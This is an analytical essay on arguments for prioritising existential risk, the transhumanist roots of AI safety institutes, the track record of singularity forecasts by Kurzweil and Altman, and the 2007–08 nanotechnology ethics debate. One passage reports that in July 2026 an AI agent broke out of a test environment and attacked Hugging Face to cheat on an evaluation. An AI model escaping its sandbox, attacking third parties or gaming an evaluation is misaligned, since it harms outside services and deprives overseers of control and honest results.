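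The argument for putting existential risks first depends mainly on how many people could live in the future. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars. Each could power a computer performing 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, or 10³⁸ in all. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling these stars would lose 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. If each star instead supported ten billion biological people, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

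These figures seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might bring settlement forward by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. A utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible should therefore choose safety over speed. (According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the term, later writers usually mean the loss from never expanding at all, whereas Bostrom's title referred to the cost of delay.)

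The 2013 paper gives a version of the argument that needs neither simulated minds nor space travel. It starts with the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third ends human history. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, that allows 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each.

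Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Reducing the risk of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, is therefore worth 100 million lives. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same reduction is worth 80 lives. A project certain to save a thousand people would then be worth more than the reduction, but if future people also count, it would be worth 100,000 times less. Most of the dispute about priorities comes from disagreement over whether to count future people.

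Bostrom also used a figure of 10⁵² simulated lives and gave it only a 1% chance of being right. Even then, he wrote, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. His own figures give 10³⁰. This error, by a factor of ten billion, doesn't change his conclusion, which is a reason for suspicion because it shows that the method isn't very sensitive to evidence.

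### Displacement by principle

Bostrom turned the argument into a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He wrote that altruism is too scarce to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects". In a note, he suggested that as people worry more about existential risk, they might worry less about smaller dangers, such as a few thousand deaths in a terrorist attack or natural disaster. This was an explicit proposal to shift concern away from present harms, though Bostrom made it because he feared that alarm about catastrophe could help justify aggression, oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties. Keeping the total amount of worry constant was a possible way to avoid this.

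This is displacement in principle, an argument that people should prefer one cause to another. Displacement in practice requires that somebody acts on the argument and that the other cause then gets less than it otherwise would have. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough describes one such shift. Toby Ord helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation, when its main concern was poverty in developing countries. Ord and the movement later embraced longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present. This account fits Thorstad's report that belief in the singularity helped move donations away from global health. But the causes that lost support were charities for the world's poor, and neither account shows that campaigns against wrongful arrests or badly paid data labelling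 lost any.

Maxipok also has a narrower scope than its critics sometimes suppose. Bostrom proposed it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and accepted that there are other moral aims. The police in Detroit, for example, owed Robert Williams a proper investigation before arresting him, even if their time would have done more good elsewhere.

The figure of 10¹⁶ lives depends on the unstated assumption that humanity survives this century and nearly all of the ten million centuries after it. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. If that risk never fell, humanity could expect to last about a thousand more years. With a billion people alive at a time, that allows ten billion future lives, a million times fewer than Bostrom's figure. The reduction in risk valued at 10⁸ lives would then be worth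 a hundred.

Bostrom expects the risk to fall sharply once humanity reaches technological maturity, because colonies in space would survive a disaster on Earth, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers would help people foresee trouble. The people in the calculation can be ordinary humans, but the reason for expecting so many of them is still largely this vision of a transformed future. Someone who rejects that vision needs another reason to expect a billion safe years.

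Another difficulty is that work claimed to reduce existential risk even minutely can seem more valuable than a hospital. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that theories of this kind have unresolved problems with extremely small probabilities. Defenders can reply that the probabilities are not small. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and in 2013 he described estimates of 10–20% for this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of today's eight billion people, which would be a great achievement even without counting future generations.

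This is a good reply, but it makes the probabilities matter a great deal, along with whether a given project lowers the risk at all. The main attraction of the astronomical numbers was that the probabilities hardly mattered. Bostrom himself wrote that saving a billion lives would almost certainly affect existential risk, for better or worse, by enough to outweigh the direct benefit of saving them. If so, one can't assume that reducing fraud or discrimination has a negligible effect on the far future. Courts that learn to hold AI companies responsible for small harms, for example, might handle large ones better. Nobody knows how big such effects are, so the argument gives no basis for ranking research on controlling AI above work on present harms.

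For people who reject the idea that creating more happy people is a reason to act, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who already exist. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that it would deprive each of the six billion people then alive of about 40 years of life, a loss he considered comparable to those from world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, extinction would be a very important concern but not an overriding one.

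He argued that the stakes could still be large because some people alive today might survive to enjoy the resources of space, thanks to a singularity or a breakthrough against ageing. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of years could be worth an enormous amount to them. But this version of the argument favours speed as well as safety, because people could die of old age while they wait. The transhumanist hope of surviving that long therefore weakens the case for caution based on future generations.

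Other moral views give reasons to prevent extinction without making it vastly more important than other goals. The philosopher Robert Adams argued that people owe some loyalty to the shared project of the human future. James Lenman, by contrast, thought it largely doesn't matter when humanity ends, provided it isn't too soon. Bostrom cited both and accepted that moral theories differ over how much priority existential risk deserves. Someone who agrees with Adams could support work to prevent extinction and still consider a famine more urgent.

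### From the Extropian list to the AI companies

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, later Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, all belonged to the Extropians' mailing list. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring the singularity about sooner, but within months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine might not be benevolent. He turned to the problem of "friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are safe for people. He still aimed to build a superintelligence and bring about the singularity, but he had changed his mind about what success would require.

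Pueyo's chronology shows how closely people who were hopeful about the Singularity worked with those who feared it. In 2006, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started a yearly Singularity Summit with the institute's backing. Two years later, Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started Singularity University, which tried to get businesses to adopt new technologies faster. Its corporate founders included Google and Nokia. In 2012, the university took over the summit and the Singularity brand, and Yudkowsky's organisation became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

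The Future of Humanity Institute gave these concerns an academic home. In 2005 the technology entrepreneur James Martin gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, and Bostrom used a small part of it to found the institute. *The misfit prodigy* repeats the story that Bostrom had impressed Martin by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the first major project, funded by the European Union, studied the ethics of human enhancement. For several years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director.

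By 2010 the institute's members had decided that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). The clearest case of displacement inside the institute is therefore that AI risk replaced enhancement, a favourite transhumanist subject. The institute also had little money at first to draw researchers away from other fields. Sandberg puts the initial funding from Martin's school at £1.3 million from 2006 to 2012. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, granted £13.3 million in 2018, but much of it remained unspent because the philosophy faculty restricted hiring. The university closed the institute in April 2024.

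By then its ideas had reached the companies building AI. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the institute's first AI conference in January 2011, where participants could read an early draft of *Superintelligence*. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. Thiel later discussed DeepMind's progress with OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman. Ough writes that Altman called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, and that Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, praised it publicly and donated to Bostrom's institute.

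People who feared superintelligence helped to create companies that pursue it. They could do so without inconsistency if they accepted the 2002 paper's argument that superintelligence should come early, because humanity would have to face its dangers anyway and it could help against others, especially nanotechnology. There was also open hostility to the warnings within the same circle. Thiel had funded Yudkowsky, but in a lecture reported in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he gave Yudkowsky as an example of a modern Antichrist, "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

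### What the ancestry proves

Transhumanists supplied the central term of the debate, founded two of its most important institutes and inspired some of the people who built the companies. But Bostrom's 2002 paper also drew on sources outside transhumanism. Along with the Extropians' magazine, a *Transhumanist FAQ* and Yudkowsky, he cited a 1996 book on human extinction by the philosopher John Leslie and a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy. He dated the first human-made existential risk to the first atomic test, when some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The central comparison in the 2013 paper came from Parfit, who had used it to discuss nuclear war.

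Fear of machines taking over is older still. Pueyo's chronology begins in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius in a New Zealand newspaper, predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. In 1961 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that a learning machine set to win a game would pursue victory under the rules it was given and ignore everything else its users wanted. His warning is very close to the problem of Bostrom's calculating device, and it does not involve enhancement or posthumanity.

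More recent warnings are harder to separate from the transhumanist tradition. In 2014 Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and three physicists wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake ever". Russell had a technical concern, that machines would pursue badly chosen objectives, but in 2013 he had given the keynote address at a conference hosted by Bostrom's institute. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, became publicly alarmed in 2023 because language models were improving much faster than they had expected. They had their own reason to worry, but by then Bostrom and Yudkowsky had spent two decades making such worries easier to express and take seriously.

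Critics often treat the transhumanist connection as damning in itself. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* describes effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies", and others trace them back to eugenics. These may be good reasons to distrust what people with these views want for the future, but they do not show that engineers can control a superintelligence. Concluding that a claim is false because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

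The origins of a claim matter when it depends on somebody's judgement. Bostrom presented the 25% figure as a subjective opinion, and one of the estimates behind the later range of 10–20% came from an informal poll of experts on catastrophic risks. People who have spent years hoping for superintelligence may well overestimate how soon it will come and how powerful it will be, since their hopes and their fears both require a very capable machine. It is less obvious that they would exaggerate the danger. A person who hopes technology will arrive in time to prevent their own death has a motive to play down the danger, and Bostrom noted in 2002 that 150,000 people were dying every day. A sceptic who discounts the 25% for these reasons must still answer the example of the calculating device, because anyone can check that reasoning without relying on Bostrom's judgement.

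## Singularity forecasts as seen by scholars of religion and technology

Many singularity forecasts come with dates, and some of those dates have passed, so they can be checked against events in a way that estimates of extinction risk cannot. Kurzweil made the best-known set in 2005, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made another in 2025, in a much calmer tone. Scholars of religion and technology mostly ask why people find such forecasts compelling and how the forecasts affect money and policy. Some take it for granted that the forecasts are wrong, so it helps to know first how accurate they have been.

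### Kurzweil's and Altman's dates

Kurzweil, who expects people and computers to merge in 2045, predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Judges in the test hold typed conversations with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. This doesn't settle the bet, because its rules require hours of questioning.

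Kurzweil's forecasts about bodies and everyday objects have been less accurate. He expected computers to disappear into clothing and spectacles by about 2010, and tiny robots to be working in people's bloodstreams in the 2020s. In his 2024 book, he moved the robots to the 2030s. Extending growth curves, a method that the philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked in 2008, has worked much better for computing than for medicine.

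In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". Kahn (2025) reported in *Past the event horizon?* that there was a heated debate about this claim on social media. Altman wrote that AI agents capable of real cognitive work had already arrived, that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do real-world tasks. He predicted that in the 2030s intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant", though people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

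| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: computers disappear into clothing and spectacles | About 2010 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | About 2029 | Open, and plausible |
| Kurzweil: people merge with computers | About 2045 | Open |
| Altman: AI works out novel insights | 2026 | Right |
| Altman: robots may do tasks in the real world | 2027 | Open |
| Altman: abundant intelligence and energy | 2030s | Open |

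The forecast for 2026 came true most clearly in mathematics. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in September AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize each, though nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The forecast's phrase "novel insights" is loose enough that a much smaller result might have satisfied it. The forecast about robots is looser still, because it says only what "may" happen and almost no outcome could contradict it.

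In July 2026 Altman went further and said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." An agent running on two OpenAI models had just broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, was not persuaded, because the models were still pursuing a task people had set, they could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

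A month earlier, Altman had expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). Vinge's singularity can't begin before machines surpass people, so Altman must mean something else by the word. In his 2025 essay, the singularity "happens bit by bit", as wonders become routine. Altman may well be right in that sense, but it is hard to see how he could be wrong, because every new ability counts as a sign that the singularity has arrived.

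### The comparison with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Kurzweil, Moravec and other AI enthusiasts with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation. He found that both groups of writers divide the world into two opposed sides, feel out of place in it, expect a radically better one to take its place, and expect to live there in purified bodies. In the AI books, ageing flesh replaces evil, a world of machine intelligence replaces heaven, and a mind copied into a computer replaces the resurrected believer.

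Geraci also spent time with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute and with users of the virtual world Second Life. He argued that the books served the field as well as their readers, because promises of salvation bring robotics prestige and public money.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist, has worked more with ordinary believers and doubters. In a 2019 article based on fieldwork online and at events, she described hope and despair among transhumanists and people preoccupied with superintelligence. In 2020 she examined Twitter posts by people who felt "blessed by the algorithm", for instance because a platform had shown their work to many people. Singler took such phrases as evidence that religious ways of thinking survive in supposedly secular talk about technology. Fieldwork like this can show what the singularity means to the people who think about it, and that the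 religious language is often their own, but it can't show how common such feelings are, because the people a researcher meets at a transhumanist event are not a random sample.

Altman fits Geraci's pattern less well than Kurzweil does. An essay for the Social Science Research Council notes a distinction between millenarianism, which usually involves a destructive upheaval before the perfect age, and millennialism, in which that age arrives more peacefully. Altman is closer to the second, since he hopes that humanity will pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence. He also shows little sense of being out of place in the present world, and he expects only "some people" to choose to "plug in". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it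 clearly would not be.

Commentators often move quickly from noting a forecast's resemblance to religion to doubting the forecast. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) wrote that the intense excitement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, made him suspicious. Such suspicion is reasonable, but it only justifies checking the forecast. Sound public health planning can also resemble a religious promise. In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a ten-year campaign to eradicate smallpox, which had killed people for thousands of years. The campaign promised to end an ancient evil by a deadline and bring a better world, and the last natural case occurred in October 1977.

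Similarities between singularity forecasts and religious ideas don't prove that the forecasts came from religion. Most people would rather not die, so a religious writer and an engineer might both imagine new bodies without one borrowing from the other. Kurzweil rejected the comparison in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), saying that his view rested on understanding, not faith.

One version of the religious explanation holds that the wish to escape death determines the dates, in which case forecasters should tend to predict human-level AI just in time to save themselves. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions and did not find it. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of the forecaster's age. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute, but the result doesn't favor the field, because forecasters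 who all say "about twenty years" in different decades are probably following a convention.

The religious reading is most useful for explaining why people care so much about these forecasts, and it can hold even if the forecasts are true. The media scholars Ballatore and Natale define a technological myth by its ability to enter the collective imagination of an era, regardless of whether it is authentic, so a forecast that comes true can still be a myth in this sense.

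### How promises turn into requirements

Geraci's point about prestige and money belongs to the wider sociology of expectations, which studies how claims about future technology affect what people do now. A laboratory promises a breakthrough, and the promise attracts investors, staff and political allies. Once they have committed themselves, the laboratory has to deliver, a change that the sociologist Harro van Lente described in the 1990s as promises turning into requirements. Rivals can't be sure the promise is empty and can't risk being left behind, so they invest too. Their spending then looks like independent evidence that the technology is coming, and people start to plan as if its arrival were certain.

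Shared expectations can shape what people do without anyone lying. Moore's law held for decades partly because every chipmaker expected the others to keep up with it and planned accordingly. Governments do something similar, and af Malmborg (2021) examines the European Commission's AI policy as a case in which a shared story about the future reduces uncertainty and helps people decide what to do.

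Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the hype around AGI differs from ordinary hype, which surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints. In what he calls "deep hype", the promise is that AGI will transform civilisation at some undefined time. This is almost impossible to check, so the hype can attract money for much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

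Vagueness is useful here because companies can revise a vague promise they haven't met. A company that promises better insulin has failed if the insulin doesn't work, but one that promises artificial general intelligence (AGI) can change the application, the date or the definition. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 although researchers did not agree on what AGI meant. Belsunces Gonçalves also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined achieving AGI partly as making at least $100 billion in profits.

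The argument about vagueness is convincing, and Altman's later remark about already being in the singularity illustrates it better than any example in the paper. The evidence for the rest is thin. Belsunces Gonçalves draws on "a series of statements and documents" from AGI leaders without listing them or explaining how he chose them, so a reader can't tell how many leaders said something different. He says the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training came after a Senate hearing that took place in May. He also treats AGI as a fiction because it is not technically feasible, but its feasibility is in dispute. Some of the promises he quotes are easy to check. For example, in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is now close.

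Héctor Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, was much more systematic. He identified 19 people who direct the funding and development of AI, collected 32 of their articles, blog posts and book chapters, and selected two texts by each of the seven who had written the most: Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. The texts date from 2017 to early 2025, just before *The Gentle Singularity*. He searched them for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as inherently the best way to solve complex social problems.

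Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences by the beliefs they express, such as that technology will bring a near-utopian future, or by how they respond to concerns about AI, such as by dismissing a worry or proposing a technical remedy. He counted the labels per thousand words and gave the more central ones double weight. For example, a 2,000-word text might have six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress, with a weight of two, and four that put efficiency first, with a weight of one. These contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If responses to concerns add two more, the text has 10 points for the doctrine. If it also has 5 points against the doctrine, its adherence score is 10 − 5 = 5. A separate balance score divides the smaller total by the sum of both, which here gives 5/15, or about 0.33. A score of 0.5 would mean an even debate.

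The executives disagreed a good deal. Andreessen's two texts were extreme and one-sided in favour of the doctrine, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety scored strongly against it. Still, ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks but managed, justified or resolved them in a way that favoured the doctrine. The fourteenth, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged none.

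Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, which Pérez-Urbina links to the boom after ChatGPT. With two texts per author, this is weak evidence. If each author were equally likely to score higher or lower, five or more would score higher about 23% of the time. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience or the occasion, and Altman's score rose sharply between two texts published within months of each other in 2024.

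A more basic difficulty is that the scores describe how the executives write about technology, not whether they are right. A writer who proposes a technical remedy earns two points for the doctrine, even if the remedy is for a technical problem such as a security flaw. Predicting that AI will transform science also earns points, whether or not AI does so. Pérez-Urbina warns against treating the scores as objective measures of what anyone believes, and he acknowledges that he did not measure the texts' effect on anyone.

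### Inevitability, and "strong" and "weak" stories about AI

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, the literary scholar James O'Sullivan called superintelligence a "quasi-political forecast" that owes little to scientific consensus, and observed that its loudest prophets are building the systems they warn about. He argued that once people accept that AGI is inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built" and leave a small group of technologists to determine everyone's future.

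O'Sullivan was right about the consensus, at least about mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. That estimate seems to have been nearly three decades too late. In 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

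His point about inevitability doesn't depend on any of this. "AI will surpass people by 2030 if companies keep building it" is a forecast, while "nobody can stop them" is a political claim that needs different evidence. Chalmers separated the two in 2010 by making his predictions conditional on nobody deciding to halt the research. Altman's essay has no such condition. He wants society to set broad bounds on how people use superintelligence, but he doesn't ask whether anyone should build it.

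Some scholars would prefer to talk less about superintelligence. Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, distinguish "strong" narratives, which give AI humanlike or superhuman faculties, from "weak" ones, which deal with what existing systems do. The terms come from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 distinction between strong and weak AI. Strong narratives are not always fiction, and weak ones are not always fact. A thriller can concern an ordinary voice assistant, and in 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine sincerely believed that a chatbot was sentient. Bory and colleagues want weak narratives at the centre of public debate because they matter more to the people who use and live with AI.

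Their distinction is useful for sorting texts, but it assumes that all existing AI is narrow, confined to particular tasks such as chess or translation. That was already debatable for chatbots in 2024. A single model that can write software, hold a conversation and work on open problems in mathematics is hard to describe as narrow, and an accurate report of what it does may now count as a strong narrative. The category of strong narratives also includes both the belief that a chatbot has feelings and the belief that AI will soon outperform scientists, although someone can easily hold one and reject the other. *Creating certainty*, a paper on "AI" as a political concept, adds that people can't simply separate the word from expectations about the future.

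Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, applied the distinction between weak and strong narratives to eight reports on future health technology that the World Health Organization published between 2021 and 2024. He found 34 instances of weak narratives and three of strong ones, two of them in identical wording. The strong instances appeared in introductory passages, where they helped to justify the exercise, and none of the reports mentioned the possibility of superintelligence. Most of the detail in the reports concerned issues such as poor data, bias, cost and unequal access.

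Tucker coded the reports alone, and 30 of the 34 weak instances came from two of them. He also set a low threshold for a strong narrative, counting a sentence that said AI and other technologies offer "transformational opportunities but also risks". But a lower threshold should have made strong narratives easier to find. At least in this area of government, grand claims about AI did not displace practical problems. The WHO screened out unlikely or unimportant applications at several stages, which probably helped.

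### When forecasts come true

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress, although the usual complaint is that such forecasts promise too much. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have had a good forecast.

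Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by the AI Futures Project, has proved only a little too fast, as events have moved at 70–90% of its pace.

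This is strong evidence that the executives' forecasts of capability had substance, though "almost everyone" needs some qualification. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median survey forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the score was 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. A typical respondent could therefore be nearly right over one year, and the large errors were underestimates.

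The forecasts in Todd's comparison also mostly concern test scores and revenue, which are easier to check than Altman's promise of abundance. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI can match Altman's timetable in mathematics while the promised prosperity fails to arrive or goes mainly to the owners of the machines. Altman partly concedes this when he makes abundance depend on "good governance" and asks that superintelligence not be too concentrated in any person, company or country, but his record on mathematics gives no particular reason to trust him on governance.

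The sociologists' account of how promises work also holds up, because it doesn't depend on the promises being false. If investors believe that powerful AI is near, they pay for the computing power that helps bring it nearer. An executive who predicts superintelligence while raising money to build it is helping to cause the predicted event, unlike an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. If such a forecast comes true, that partly reflects the executive's influence, and it doesn't show that the same thing would have happened if investors or governments had chosen differently.

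That influence has limits. Kurzweil's medical robots also had an enthusiastic promoter, but they have still not been built. Promises explain why investors fund AI better than they explain why customers pay for it every month, since customers can see whether it works. Money and belief can speed up the development of a technology that is possible, but people still have to find out whether it is possible.

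## The nanotechnology ethics debate of 2007 and 2008

Philosophers had much the same argument about nanotechnology almost twenty years ago. Nanotechnology involves making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, where substances can behave in unfamiliar ways. Companies were using it in everyday products such as textiles and cosmetics, but its more enthusiastic promoters expected an end to ageing, brain implants that extend the mind, and machines that build goods atom by atom. A growing number of ethicists were debating whether people should want these things.

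In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued that people should mostly stop doing "speculative ethics", his term for ethical debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were on its way. He criticised opponents of transhumanism as well as transhumanists, because arguing at length against immortality also helps make it look like a real prospect. Critics of AI extinction warnings have since used similar reasoning.

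### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann's clearest example concerns research on ageing. He considers it perfectly legitimate to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. He objects when this becomes an accusation that anyone who doubts such research can succeed soon is complicit in murder. Anyone who accepts the accusation must support the research now, even though the original statement concerned a remote possibility and nobody has since added any evidence about the research. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening" the conditional.

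Even if A would lead to problem B, we can't conclude that we will face B without first showing that A will happen. But if A has a 5% chance of happening, B has at least a 5% chance too, and it may be worth preparing for if it is bad enough. Nordmann's argument therefore works only against people who don't try to estimate how likely A is.

Some of the writers he quotes did skip it. A *Guardian* article described a future thirty years away in which people expect to live to 110 and routinely use brain implants, and called it "anything but" far-fetched. It based this on the scenario being the most conservative of several under debate, rather than on any findings by brain researchers. James Wilsdon of the think tank Demos, though not an uncritical enthusiast, described enhancement as moving from science fiction to the laboratory and on to the marketplace within half a sentence.

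The murder example is weaker because, as the philosopher Rebecca Roache pointed out in her 2008 reply to Nordmann, he does not attribute the accusation to anyone. The closest he comes is quoting Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

### Conflation, straw men and the burden of proof

Nordmann also accuses enthusiasts of conflating all technology into one continuous effort to improve people. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had written that agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport are all attempts to transcend our nature. On this view, radical enhancement is more of the same, and objecting to it makes no more sense than objecting to plumbing. Nordmann replies that plumbing leaves people as limited as they were and makes the world easier for them to live in. Spectacles help a weak eye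 in the same way, whereas stopping ageing would remove a limit.

This distinction is useful for forecasting, because centuries of improvements in technologies such as plumbing are no evidence that anyone can enhance a brain. It is less useful as a moral boundary, because Nordmann has to group vaccines, which change the body for years, with spectacles, as things that help vulnerable people get further with limited means.

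Nordmann's main example of a straw man comes from a 2006 paper by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. They suggested that much opposition to enhancing intelligence comes from status quo bias, an unreasoned preference for the way things are. To detect it, they would ask someone who opposes raising human intelligence whether lowering it would be better. They argue that anyone who rejects both changes seems to think the present level is about right, and should be able to explain why. Nordmann objects that this turns sceptics into believers in a perfect human nature, when many of them deny that a human being is a collection of settings that engineers can adjust one at a time.

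Nordmann adds that Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on the wrong people. Anyone who wants action on global warming must produce evidence of the threat, but here the people who decline to prepare for enhancement must show that they aren't biased. He compares this to creationists who want equal treatment for their doctrine because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. The comparison is unfair, because Bostrom and Ord were asking whether enhancement would be good, not whether it was coming, and a person can take their test while rejecting every forecast of enhancement. But Nordmann is right that the test can't show that people should prepare, since its result gives nobody a reason to expect enhancement.

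Nordmann found a similar reversal in another of Bostrom's essays from 2006. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as the opposite assumption, and that it was therefore important to consider that "intelligent machines will be built within 50 years". Nordmann took Bostrom to be inferring from this uncertainty that the two assumptions were equally probable. Bostrom made the more modest claim that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI depends on a big assumption that could turn out to be false, which would be true even if the chance of such AI were only 20%.

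Nordmann called the prospect "incredible". Twenty years into Bostrom's fifty-year timeframe, AI is solving important open problems in mathematics, and some forecasters expect it to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Even if they are wrong by decades, the possibility deserved attention in 2006. But this doesn't mean every prospect deserves attention just because nobody can rule it out, since nobody could rule out immortality or atom-by-atom factories either. Only evidence about the research can show which prospects are worth preparing for. Nordmann demanded such evidence from others but offered none about AI.

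### The contrast with global warming

Nordmann treated the response to global warming as a model for how people ought to think about the future. Politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough. Then they looked for ways to slow or stop it, though he doubted they were doing enough. The warning that the Netherlands might be under water within decades led people to ask whether the trend would continue and how to prevent it. He wrote that nobody was calling for an ethics of life in a submerged world.

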